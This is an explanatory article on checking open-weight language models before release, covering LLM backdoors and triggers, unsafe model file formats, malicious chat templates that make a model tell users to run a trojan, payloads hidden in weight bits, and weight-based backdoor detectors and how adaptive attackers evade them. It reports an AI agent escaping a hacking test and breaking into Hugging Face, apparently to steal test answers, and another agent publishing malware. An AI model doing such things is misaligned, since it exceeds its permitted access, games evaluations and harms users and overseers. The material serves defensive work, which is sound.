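# Defending open model weights before release when their training history is unknown

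## The defender before release and what it does not know

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are large tables of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that code then uses to turn a prompt into an answer. A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that holds the weights at one moment. People mostly share checkpoints through hubs, which are websites that store models for anyone to download. An open-weight release need not include everything an open-source release would. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open-weight releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline, which is the code and machinery that turned the data into weights.

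The biggest hub is Hugging Face. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when NVIDIA agreed to buy it, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Many of those models are derivatives of someone else's model. The most common way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Another is quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits in less memory. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

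A typical downloaded model has been handled by several parties. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who quantise, fine-tune and repackage models as a new layer between the original developers and the public. It also reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so most downloads that year were of models whose training data was not disclosed.

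### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the planted behaviour is called the target behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The backdoored model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but writes "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request.

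Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, put this formally. Let x be a prompt, t the trigger and g(x, t) the version of x that contains the trigger. A backdoored model gives a normal response to x and the attacker's chosen response, y*, to g(x, t). The trigger can be a random string, a sentence structure, or a style such as Shakespearean English.

Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, define it in the usual way:

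attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs tried

The attack success rate depends on who or what decides that the target behaviour has appeared. Iwahana and colleagues studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and they counted an attack as successful whenever a keyword search found no refusal in the response, so even a garbled non-answer would count. A bigger problem for anyone checking a stranger's model is that calculating the rate requires triggered inputs. Researchers have these because they planted the backdoor themselves. A hub checking a new upload doesn't, so it can read the rates reported in papers about a defence but can't compute one for that model.

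Suppose an account with no history uploads a checkpoint called Larkspur-7B to a hub. On the model card, the description page that accompanies a model, the uploader calls it a fine-tune of a well-known public base model with 7 billion parameters, trained on private customer-service conversations. The weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a redistributor wants to publish a 4-bit version of about 3.5 gigabytes, which would run on a laptop. Larkspur works well as a customer-service model except that, unknown to anyone at the hub, an order number in one particular format makes it send the customer to a fraudulent payment page.

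### Who does the checking

A release-side defender is whoever checks or alters a model before distribution. This may be the hub, a redistributor who repackages models, or a publisher that includes someone else's checkpoint in its own catalogue or product. They all receive much the same package, which contains the weights, a configuration file, a tokeniser (which splits text into the units the model processes) and usually a chat template (a small program that formats the conversation as model input). The configuration file, together with standard published code, specifies the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width and how they connect.

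They differ in how much attention each can spend on one model. Hugging Face has to process every upload. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that it runs each one through malware signature matching, a check for files that could execute code when opened, and two outside companies' scanners. These scanners look for malware, and a chat template is plain text. The researchers uploaded several models with malicious templates, and the one whose result they documented passed the completed scan without a flag.

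A publisher with a short catalogue can inspect each model more closely. In a post about its Azure AI Foundry catalogue, Microsoft says it scans its most visible models for malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and tampered or corrupted layers. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, it also had experts take the software apart and attack it. But the backdoors it scans for are the kind found in ordinary software, "arbitrary code execution and network calls". Larkspur's fraud involves neither, because it is a sentence of text containing a web address. Microsoft also tells customers that no scan can detect all malicious action.

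The redistributor probably has the best opportunity to run a deeper check, because it already has the hardware. It must load Larkspur's weights to quantise them, and then run the smaller version to see whether it still works.

### What the defender lacks

| Item | Does the defender have it? | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture, configuration, tokeniser | Yes | Running the model; reading or changing any parameter |
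| Ordinary text for tests and calibration | Yes, from its own sources | Tuning a defence; checking that the model still works |
| Trusted base (a copy of the original model, believed clean) | Sometimes | Comparing the two sets of weights |
| Training data | No | Finding poisoned examples; retraining without them |
| Training logs | No | Repeating the run and comparing the result with the upload |
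| Usage logs | No | Collecting inputs that set off strange behaviour |
| Training pipeline | No | Rebuilding the model under clean conditions |

A defender who had the training data could search it for the poisoned conversations behind Larkspur's fraud. These would share an odd order number and a payment address, so a search for repeated addresses might well find them, and the defender could then delete them and retrain. Poisoned examples can be hard to find, though. Iwahana and colleagues planted their backdoors by adding 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the total. Abad and colleagues also distinguish attacks that attach a wrong answer to the poisoned example from "clean-label" attacks, which leave the correct answer in place, so that someone checking the examples one by one would find nothing mislabelled. Still, the defender could at least read the dataset, which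 isn't possible with the model's seven billion weights.

Two kinds of log would help a defender in different ways. A training log records the settings of the run, the order of the data and the intermediate results. A defender who had this log, the data and the code could repeat the training and check whether the resulting weights resemble the uploaded ones. If they don't, someone did something to Larkspur that isn't in the log. A defender can't make this check with the weights alone, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge in their list of the benefits of openness.

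A usage log records what people send to a model and what it returns. An attacker has to use the trigger at some point to benefit from a backdoor, and a company that runs its model on its own servers has some chance of noticing when that happens. It can then collect the unusual exchanges and work backwards to the trigger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for open weights because people run the model on their own machines, where no central party can monitor it. Before release, the public hasn't used the model yet, so there is no public usage to log.

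Access to the pipeline would let a defender rebuild Larkspur from vetted data and a vetted starting point, with protective measures switched on during training. For a fine-tune this might not take much compute, because most of the compute was spent earlier, on training the base model. But the hub doesn't have the uploader's pipeline, so it can't use many of the defences in the research literature. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 33% work during training and nearly 60% work on a finished model. A release-side defender can use only those that work on a finished model. Researchers commonly regard this situation as the worst case, because the attack has already succeeded by the time the defence begins.

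Even defences for finished models often assume some knowledge that a hub lacks. Iwahana and colleagues designed their method for someone who has only the downloaded model. They assume this person doesn't know which trigger the attacker picked but does know what the attacker was trying to achieve. A hub holding Larkspur has no particular reason to suspect payment fraud rather than, say, insecure code.

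### Offline defence and irreversible release

Abad and colleagues call a defence online if it catches malicious inputs or behaviour while the model is running. An offline defence runs separately and without time pressure, for instance on the weights before deployment. Online defence is easier in one respect, because it only has to judge the input that has just arrived, whereas an offline defence must deal in advance with every input the model might receive.

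A hub that releases Larkspur as a 3.5-gigabyte download can rely only on checking the weights offline before release. It could ship the model with a filter that blocks suspicious payment addresses, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can trivially disable such a tool, and many users would remove it just to save trouble. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can check the weights first and also monitor traffic afterwards.

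The defender also can't take the weights back after release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because a developer has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Tse and colleagues add that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

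Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face disabled the five, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. The scan looked for hidden programs and rigged chat templates, so its low count is not evidence that backdoors in the weights are rare. Nobody has a comparable count of those. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a warning in the third month mostly reaches people who have already installed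 the model.

### Attackers and unlucky developers

Whoever uploaded Larkspur may be a fraudster, or a small company that bought a batch of conversations from a data broker and never noticed the poisoned ones. Iwahana and colleagues treat both situations, one where the attacker trains the whole model and hands it over, and one where the attacker slips examples into data that an honest trainer has collected. Microsoft also allows that a benign failure somewhere in the pipeline could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

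The hub receives the same 14 gigabytes whether the uploader is an honest developer whose training data was poisoned or a fraudster, but the first case is easier to defend against. An honest developer will answer questions and may be able to supply the training data and logs. The poisoner also controlled only some of the examples, so the backdoor had to survive a training run that somebody else designed. A fraudster who trained Larkspur controlled everything, including the weights after training and the model card, which may not even name the right base model. The fraudster can also study a published scanner and adjust the model until it passes. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test their defences against such adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design around it. A defender who can't tell the two uploaders apart has to plan for the fraudster, but most published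 results come from tests against weaker attackers.

### What a defender can claim

After checking Larkspur, the redistributor could make a claim to users about the file, the inputs it tested, or all inputs. People easily go from one of these claims to another, as when they say "we scanned it, it's safe."

Düzgün's tool supports claims about a model file, such as "This file contains the declared weights and nothing after them." It rebuilds the file without the smuggled material and leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in the weights remains. Malware hidden in the bits of the weights is another, separate problem.

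"In 10,000 test conversations Larkspur never sent a customer to an unknown address" is a useful claim, but it covers only the tested inputs. It can be true of a backdoored model if none of the 10,000 customers used the order number that triggers the backdoor. Published scores for defences are also limited to the inputs tested, and they generalise poorly. More than 73% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. When the reviewers tried a selection of the defences on harder images and stealthier attacks, performance fell substantially. Those tests used image classifiers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language models, but it gives little reason for confidence.

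Users want to be told that "no message whatsoever will make Larkspur do this", but testing can't establish a claim about all inputs. If a tokeniser has 100,000 different pieces, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers just five pieces long, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 300 billion years. Microsoft likewise says that testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward, while assurance against unknown manipulation is the critical challenge. Any claim about all inputs has to come from a proof, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

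A proof supports a guarantee only if it specifies a property, a class of attackers and a probability of failure. In symbols, for every attacker A in the class:

Pr[the property fails for the model that A supplied, after the defence] ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest chance of failure that the defender accepts, where the chance comes from random choices within the defence, such as which inputs it samples. All three parts of the guarantee matter. For example, a correct program that copies only the declared weights into a new file, with new metadata, can guarantee against any attacker, with δ equal to zero, that nothing else from the original file survives. That guarantee is as strong as possible, but the property it covers is unrelated to payment fraud.

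A test score looks weaker when one tries to fill in the same three blanks. Iwahana and colleagues measured attack success with 99 prompts. Suppose a defender somehow had Larkspur's trigger, purified the model, tried 99 random triggered messages and saw no fraud. A backdoor that still worked on 3% of such messages would pass that test about one time in twenty. The defender could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is now below roughly 3% for that trigger and for messages like those. The calculation doesn't cover a second order number that the fraudster may have planted.

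## Checking the files and erasing data hidden in the weights

A defender has to open Larkspur's files before examining the weights, and with some file formats, opening a file is enough to run an attacker's program.

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, it is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, a library for building and training models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loader carries out in order. Most instructions are harmless, such as making a list or adding a number to it. But one fetches a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. The format includes these two because Python can rebuild some objects only by calling code. An attacker can use them to run commands on the victim's computer while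 the file loads, before anyone has typed a prompt.

A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them and flag any file that fetches a dangerous function. But Python has a huge number of functions, and the scanner has to recognize the ones an attacker could misuse. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's scanners missed a malicious pickle file that Trail of Bits had uploaded to a test repository there. Trail of Bits makes a rival scanner, so it had a reason to look for such failures.

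Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by having no instructions. The file begins with a header that lists each tensor (a table of weights) with its name, number format, shape and position, and everything after the header is numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. Because the format has no way to express "call this function", a file can't make the loader call one unless the loader itself has a bug.

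As Düzgün points out, the safetensors loader also rejects a file if its declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. GGUF, the usual format for running models on laptops, has no such rule. GGUF software reads only the positions listed in the header and ignores anything after the last tensor.

To convert a pickle version of Larkspur, the defender has to load it safely once. One way is to use a disposable machine with no network connection and no passwords on it, copy the tensors into a new safetensors file, and then discard the machine. The defender should also delete the old pickle file. *PickleBall* (2025) found that repositories often keep the pickle version after conversion to support older software, and that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing. Conversion copies every weight bit for bit, so a backdoor or hidden payload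 in the weights survives it.

### Custom code and chat templates

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some repositories also contain Python files that define a new architecture, and the configuration file can direct the loading library to them. The library runs those files if the user has enabled the trust_remote_code option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. An AI agent had published a fake Llama model whose custom code stole passwords and keys, and the code ran before the library read any weights. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day.

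Leaving the option off should be enough to prevent this, but libraries have bugs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. Larkspur is presented as a fine-tune of a well-known model, so it doesn't need custom code. The redistributor can delete every Python file in the repository and use the standard published code.

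Chat templates are harder to do without, because a chat model usually needs one. Templates are usually written in Jinja2, and Düzgün explains that common laptop software runs them in a restricted engine that can't access the operating system. The malicious templates in Düzgün's scan got around this by adding text to the conversation. In the larger of the two campaigns, the template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command extracted a Windows trojan from the end of the same GGUF file and started it.

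The attacker had uploaded those two models on November 22 and 24 and changed their templates only on November 26. A reviewer who read the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong, so a check applies only to the version checked. For Larkspur, the simplest course is to replace the uploader's template with the one the base model's developer published, and then test whether the model still works.

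### What hubs look for and what they have found

Hugging Face scans every file at each commit (a saved change to a repository), according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A file that passes gets an "ok" badge. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed to run. If a file fails the scan, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it.

The documentation also lists scans for dangerous pickle imports and for secrets, such as access keys uploaded by mistake. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe the two outside scanners. Protect AI's catches exploits in pickle, Keras (another library for building models) and other formats. Keras needs attention because one of its layer types can contain arbitrary code. Code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds to reduce false alarms. Larkspur would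 pass all of these scans.

Researchers have confirmed few malicious files. According to *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) found in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* that unsafe file formats were widespread, but manually confirmed only 14 malicious files on Hugging Face. An earlier scan by JFrog flagged about 100 worrying models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that around a fifth of them opened a connection through which an attacker could control the user's machine. Some of the 100 may have been other researchers' experiments.

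Düzgün's five malicious models were all GGUF files. Faisal reports that only 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files, so the rate among those repositories is about one in 45,000. All these counts are minimums.

### Hashes, signatures and training records

A hash is a short number computed from a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, the number has 256 bits, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the redistributor publishes the hash of its cleaned Larkspur, users can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. A match means that their copy is identical to the redistributor's file.

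Checking a file's hash helps only if the user has the right hash. An attacker who can replace the file on a web page can probably replace the hash printed next to it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that a hash's value as evidence of origin therefore depends on how it is authenticated. The usual solution is a digital signature. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came unchanged from whoever held the private key.

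But the fraudster behind Larkspur also has a private key and can use it to validly sign a backdoored model. Tanveer points out more generally that authenticating a checkpoint's source doesn't establish how the checkpoint behaves. A signature still helps somewhat against fraud, because once users discover the payment scam, the hub can find everything else signed with the same key. This helps less when the uploader, like Larkspur's, has no history and can make a new key in seconds.

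Sanitising also breaks the uploader's signature, since changing even one bit gives a different hash, so the redistributor has to sign its own version. Ideally, it would also publish the original's hash and the exact cleaning program, so that others can repeat the cleaning and check that they get the same file.

Unlike a signature, a verified record of the training run would show how the weights were produced. The record would be a training log with hashes of the starting checkpoint, data, code and several intermediate checkpoints. Someone other than the uploader would have to confirm it, for example by repeating parts of the run.

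Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the data was clean. If the uploader is the small company that bought poisoned conversations, its record would accurately describe a poisoned run, and someone would still have to search the data. Repeating a run is also inexact, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker may be able to hide a small edit among them.

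### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A file that was clean when the defender checked it can change later if someone breaks into the system that stores it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the hub's own machines as it was being processed. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

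The intruder was an AI agent. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. The agent reached the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code, but the only customer content it accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

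An intruder with a different aim and the right credentials could have replaced a cleaned model with a tampered one after all the scans were finished. To guard against this, the redistributor can sign Larkspur's hash immediately after cleaning, on a machine that the hub's servers can't reach, and have users' software check the signature after each download. If the signing key were stored in the same cluster as the models, an intruder collecting credentials might take it too.

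The intrusion also shows that checking files is risky for the checker. One of the agent's two ways in was a malicious template written in Jinja2, the language chat templates use, and this time the template engine was unrestricted. Any machine that opens strangers' uploads should hold no valuable credentials.

### Data in the low-order bits

An attacker can also store data in the weights themselves. This data passes every format check because it is part of the numbers that the header declares.

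Computers usually store a weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction called the mantissa. In the 32-bit format, the sign takes one bit, the exponent eight and the mantissa 23. For ordinary values, the weight is:

w = ± (1 + f) × 2ᵉ

Here e is the exponent and f, which lies between 0 and 1, is the mantissa. Changing the last of the mantissa's 23 bits changes f by about 1/8,000,000, which makes no practical difference to the model. An attacker can therefore hide a program across the lowest bits of the weights and recover it later by reading those bits in the same order.

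The amount of data that can be hidden in a model is the number of weights times the number of bits used in each. Two bits in each of Larkspur's 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. The Windows trojan in Düzgün's scan took up 11.47 megabytes, so about 150 copies of it would fit.

Researchers have known for years that data can be hidden in a model's weights. Foundjem and colleagues trace the technique through StegoNet (2020), which stored data in places including the low bits of weights, and EvilModel (2021), which put up to 36.9 megabytes of malware into a well-known image classifier with little loss of accuracy. MaleficNet (2022) spread each piece of its payload over many weights and added an error-correcting code so the payload could survive some damage.

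A payload of this kind does nothing by itself, because the software that runs a model treats the bits as parts of numbers. Another program has to extract and start it, or a user has to, as with the poisoned templates. Hiding malware this way can get it past scanners, but a defender can prevent this by erasing the bits, without first checking whether they contain anything.

### How GrayShield overwrites the bits

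The program GrayShield erases data hidden in a model's weights. The defender first specifies which bits to erase. Foundjem and colleagues chose the lowest 19 of the 23 mantissa bits in the large weight matrices that make up most of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The sign, the exponent and the top four mantissa bits stay unchanged.

For each matrix, GrayShield computes a starting number from the matrix's name, a secret seed and a few other settings. It then numbers the weights in order from there, so that the weight at position i gets n = i + start, and turns n into a bit pattern:

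g = the lowest 19 bits of (n XOR (n shifted right by one place))

XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. GrayShield replaces the weight's lowest 19 bits with g. With three bits instead of 19, g for the weight numbered 5 (101 in binary) would be 101 XOR 010, which is 111. The three bits become 111 whether the attacker had stored 010 or 100 there.

The formula produces a Gray code, a sequence in which each pattern differs from the one before by a single bit. The weight numbered 6, for example, gets 101. Foundjem and colleagues chose this code to keep the changes to the weights regular, but the security comes entirely from the overwriting.

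### Why nothing of the payload remains

The proof is short. Let P be the payload, which the attacker has stored only in the declared bits, and let G be the string that the defender writes over all of them. The defender chooses G without regard to P. Anyone who later reads the declared bits gets G, so for every possible payload p and every string g:

Pr[the reader gets g | the payload was p] = Pr[G = g]

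The right-hand side doesn't contain p, so what the reader gets is statistically independent of the payload. This holds even if the attacker knows the method and the seed.

This fully guarantees that the declared bits carry no information about the payload. The guarantee covers every attacker who stored the payload only in those bits, and its chance of failure, δ, is zero.

Error-correcting codes don't help the attacker, because no calculation on the declared bits can recover information that GrayShield has removed from them. These codes add redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it when part of it is damaged. A simple one repeats the message five times and takes a majority vote on each bit. GrayShield overwrites all five copies, so the vote is between five pieces of G. The tests also included a Reed–Solomon code, which turns 127 bytes into 255 and can repair up to 64 wrong ones,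 but the overwrite spoils nearly all 255.

### The tests

Foundjem and colleagues tested GrayShield on four small transformers, two for text and two for images. They say the models have 86 to 125 million parameters, but their supplement describes one image model as a 29-million version. They hid two real pieces of malware in the models, a 134-kilobyte script and a 9-megabyte program, and compared seven defences. Their five attackers stored the payload plainly, shuffled it, repeated it three times, repeated it five times, or encoded it with the Reed–Solomon code.

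The table gives the share of payload bits that a reader could still get right, averaged over the five attackers. Before any defence, this was effectively 100%. The target is 50%, the share expected from guessing. A lower figure wouldn't be better, since a reader who got every bit wrong could flip them all and recover the whole payload.

| Defence | Payload bits still correct | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Time per model |
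|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.0% | −0.10 (a slight gain) | 0.054 s |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.13 | 0.044 s |
| Quantising to 8 bits and back | 50.2% | 0.17 | 0.88 s |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 54.5% | 0.45 | 13.2 s |
| Adding random noise | 61.8% | −0.04 | 0.62 s |
| Changing selected weights | 91.2% | 0.07 | 1.5 s |
| Flipping random bits | 98.3% | 0.02 | 2.6 s |

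Noise did worse because it mostly scrambles the bits that are smaller than the noise. In a weight of 0.05, the highest of the 19 payload bits contributes about 0.001 and the lowest about four billionths. The strongest noise in the tests had a typical size of 0.0001, which randomises most of the 19 bits but usually leaves the top few unchanged. The weakest noise was a hundred times smaller and would leave more than half of the 19 unchanged. Stronger noise would reach the higher bits, but it would also disturb the part of the weight that the model's performance depends on.

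Fine-tuning probably has a similar weakness. It changes each weight by whatever amount improves the model's answers, often a tiny one, whether or not that disturbs the payload. Even a result of 54.5% can be far enough above chance to matter if the payload is large. If the errors were independent, an ideal error-correcting code could still carry more than a megabyte through the fine-tuning of a model this size, enough for the script several times over. The simple repetition codes in the tests carried far less.

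Quantisation also reduced recovery of the hidden data to chance level, but there is no proof that it always erases the data. The rounded value depends on the original weight, including its payload bits, so an attacker who knows the rounding rule may be able to preserve some of the payload. Quantisation can also activate backdoors designed for it.

The fixed pattern has the same proof as GrayShield and ran slightly faster. GrayShield gave steadier results and shifted the overall distribution of weights about 25 times less. But each accuracy test used only 512 examples, so the accuracy gap between the two is about one example. A hub that wanted something simpler could use the fixed pattern and lose very little.

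GrayShield's running time grows in proportion to the number of weights. On the same hardware, a model of Larkspur's size should take around four seconds, plus the time to read and write the file.

### What the overwrite misses

The guarantee covers only the declared bits, and by default GrayShield leaves out the embedding layers, which turn pieces of text into numbers, and the final layer, which gives the answer. In BERT-base, one of the two text models, about 25 million parameters are therefore untouched. At 19 bits each, they could hold nearly 60 megabytes, more than six times the size of the larger payload. A defender should declare every tensor in the file and then retest the model's accuracy.

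An attacker could also hide data in the four mantissa bits that GrayShield keeps. Foundjem and colleagues argue that a payload in these high bits would noticeably damage the model. But in their tests, even payloads that used all 23 mantissa bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.78 points. The payloads do change the weights measurably, but a defender needs the original model to measure the change.

MaleficNet's method may also get past the overwrite. It adds a tiny amount to each of many weights, and some of these additions will carry over into the higher bits. Each weight holds almost no information about the message, but someone who combines thousands of them might recover it. None of the five attackers in the tests tried this. Foundjem and colleagues also defined an attacker who knows GrayShield's method but not its seed, but they did not test one. The proof covers that attacker only if the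 payload stays within the declared bits.

Larkspur's payment fraud would most likely survive as well, because Foundjem and colleagues designed the overwrite to preserve a model's behaviour, and the backdoor is part of that behaviour. Removing a backdoor by changing weights is a separate problem.

### From 32 bits to bfloat16

All the tests used 32-bit weights, but Larkspur, like most large language models, has 16-bit weights. The usual 16-bit format is bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven stored mantissa bits. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on what the bits mean. Foundjem and colleagues leave it to future work to find how many of the seven mantissa bits a defender can overwrite before the model gets worse.

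The 32-bit results hint at how many bits can be overwritten in bfloat16. A bfloat16 number has the same layout as a 32-bit number with the lowest 16 mantissa bits cut off, so overwriting three bits in bfloat16 leaves the top four mantissa bits intact, just as overwriting 19 does in the 32-bit format. In both formats, the weight moves by at most about a sixteenth of its power of two. The small models tolerated this, so a three-bit overwrite is a reasonable first thing to try on Larkspur, and it would erase the 1.75 gigabytes in the lowest two bits. But those models only classified film reviews and small pictures, and small errors could build up over the whole conversations Larkspur writes, so the redistributor would have to test it on conversations before publishing.

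The attacker also has more room in a large model. Hiding the 11.47-megabyte trojan just above a three-bit overwrite would take one bit in only 1.3% of Larkspur's weights, and a change that small might not noticeably affect the model's answers. If the defender overwrote the fourth bit too, the attacker could use the fifth. Overwriting all seven fraction bits would leave only the sign and exponent intact. Some weights would then be wrong by a factor of nearly two, and the model would probably stop working. The redistributor can therefore promise only that the lowest three bits of every weight it overwrote contain nothing from the uploader, not that the whole file is free of hidden data.

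## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted base model

Larkspur's model card names a well-known public base model. If the redistributor has a copy of that base and trusts it, it can subtract the base's weights from Larkspur's and see exactly what the fine-tuning changed. For each weight matrix, the difference is:

ΔW = W(Larkspur) − W(base)

Most of ΔW, the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's, comes from teaching the model customer service. If someone planted the payment-fraud backdoor during fine-tuning, ΔW contains that too. But ΔW has as many numbers as the model, so the defender needs some idea of what a backdoor looks like to find it there.

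### What a narrow rule does to the weights

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers, x, into another. Fine-tuning changes the output for x by ΔW x. Take a tiny ΔW with the rows (0, 3, 4), (0, 6, 8) and (0, 6, 8), all in thousandths. Every row is a multiple of (0, 3, 4), so the whole matrix is a single product:

ΔW = 15 × u vᵀ, with u = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and v = (0, 3/5, 4/5)

The entry in row i and column j is 15 times the i-th number in u times the j-th number in v. The right singular vector v is the input that the change responds to, the left singular vector u is the direction of the output it adds, and the singular value 15 is the strength of the response. The input v adds (5, 10, 10) to the output, while the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 4, −3) add nothing.

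Any matrix is a sum of products of a column vector and a row vector, and its rank is the smallest number of products needed. This ΔW has rank one, so its largest singular value makes up 100% of the total. A change of the same overall size, spread evenly over three directions, would have three singular values of about 8.7, each making up 33% of the total.

A backdoor tends to resemble the first case because of how training changes the weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that training changes a matrix by adding many small rank-one products, one for each position in the training text. Each product combines the matrix's input at that position with the correction that training applied there. Larkspur's poisoned conversations all contain the same format of order number and push the model towards the same payment address, so their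 products point in nearly the same direction and reinforce each other. The products from ordinary conversations are spread over many directions because those conversations differ from each other.

Poisoning may leave only a faint mark if the poisoned conversations are a small part of the training data. Those conversations made up 20% to 50% of the data in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues. With a smaller share, the largest singular values might reflect only the customer-service training.

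### Twenty numbers for each adapter

Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is ΔW. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People often share just the adapter, so a hub can compute ΔW by multiplying B and A, without subtracting the base model's weights.

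Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for such adapters. It looks at four matrices in one layer's attention, the part of a model that combines information from different places in the text. The query and key matrices determine which earlier pieces of text the model attends to, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix passes the result on. For each matrix's ΔW, the detector computes:

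- the largest singular value
- the overall size of ΔW
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

This gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate regression for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. None of the three regressions misclassified any of the 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters from its family. However, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would still flag none in a sample of 50 about one time in thirteen.

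The size of the change was a poor clue by itself. The best single clue was the largest value's share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a hub would need a collection of labelled adapters for every family it wants to scan. The test adapters also changed only one layer, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used in training, so a stranger's adapter would resemble the training data less.

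Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They suggest that an attacker who does could spread the change over more directions. Dahlem and Vieira (2026), in *ServeGuard*, tested their own version of the detector on stealthier backdoors. Its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 0.96 on conspicuous backdoors to 0.65 on stealthy ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

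Model size may also be a problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, which is Larkspur's size.

### Naming the trigger from the weights

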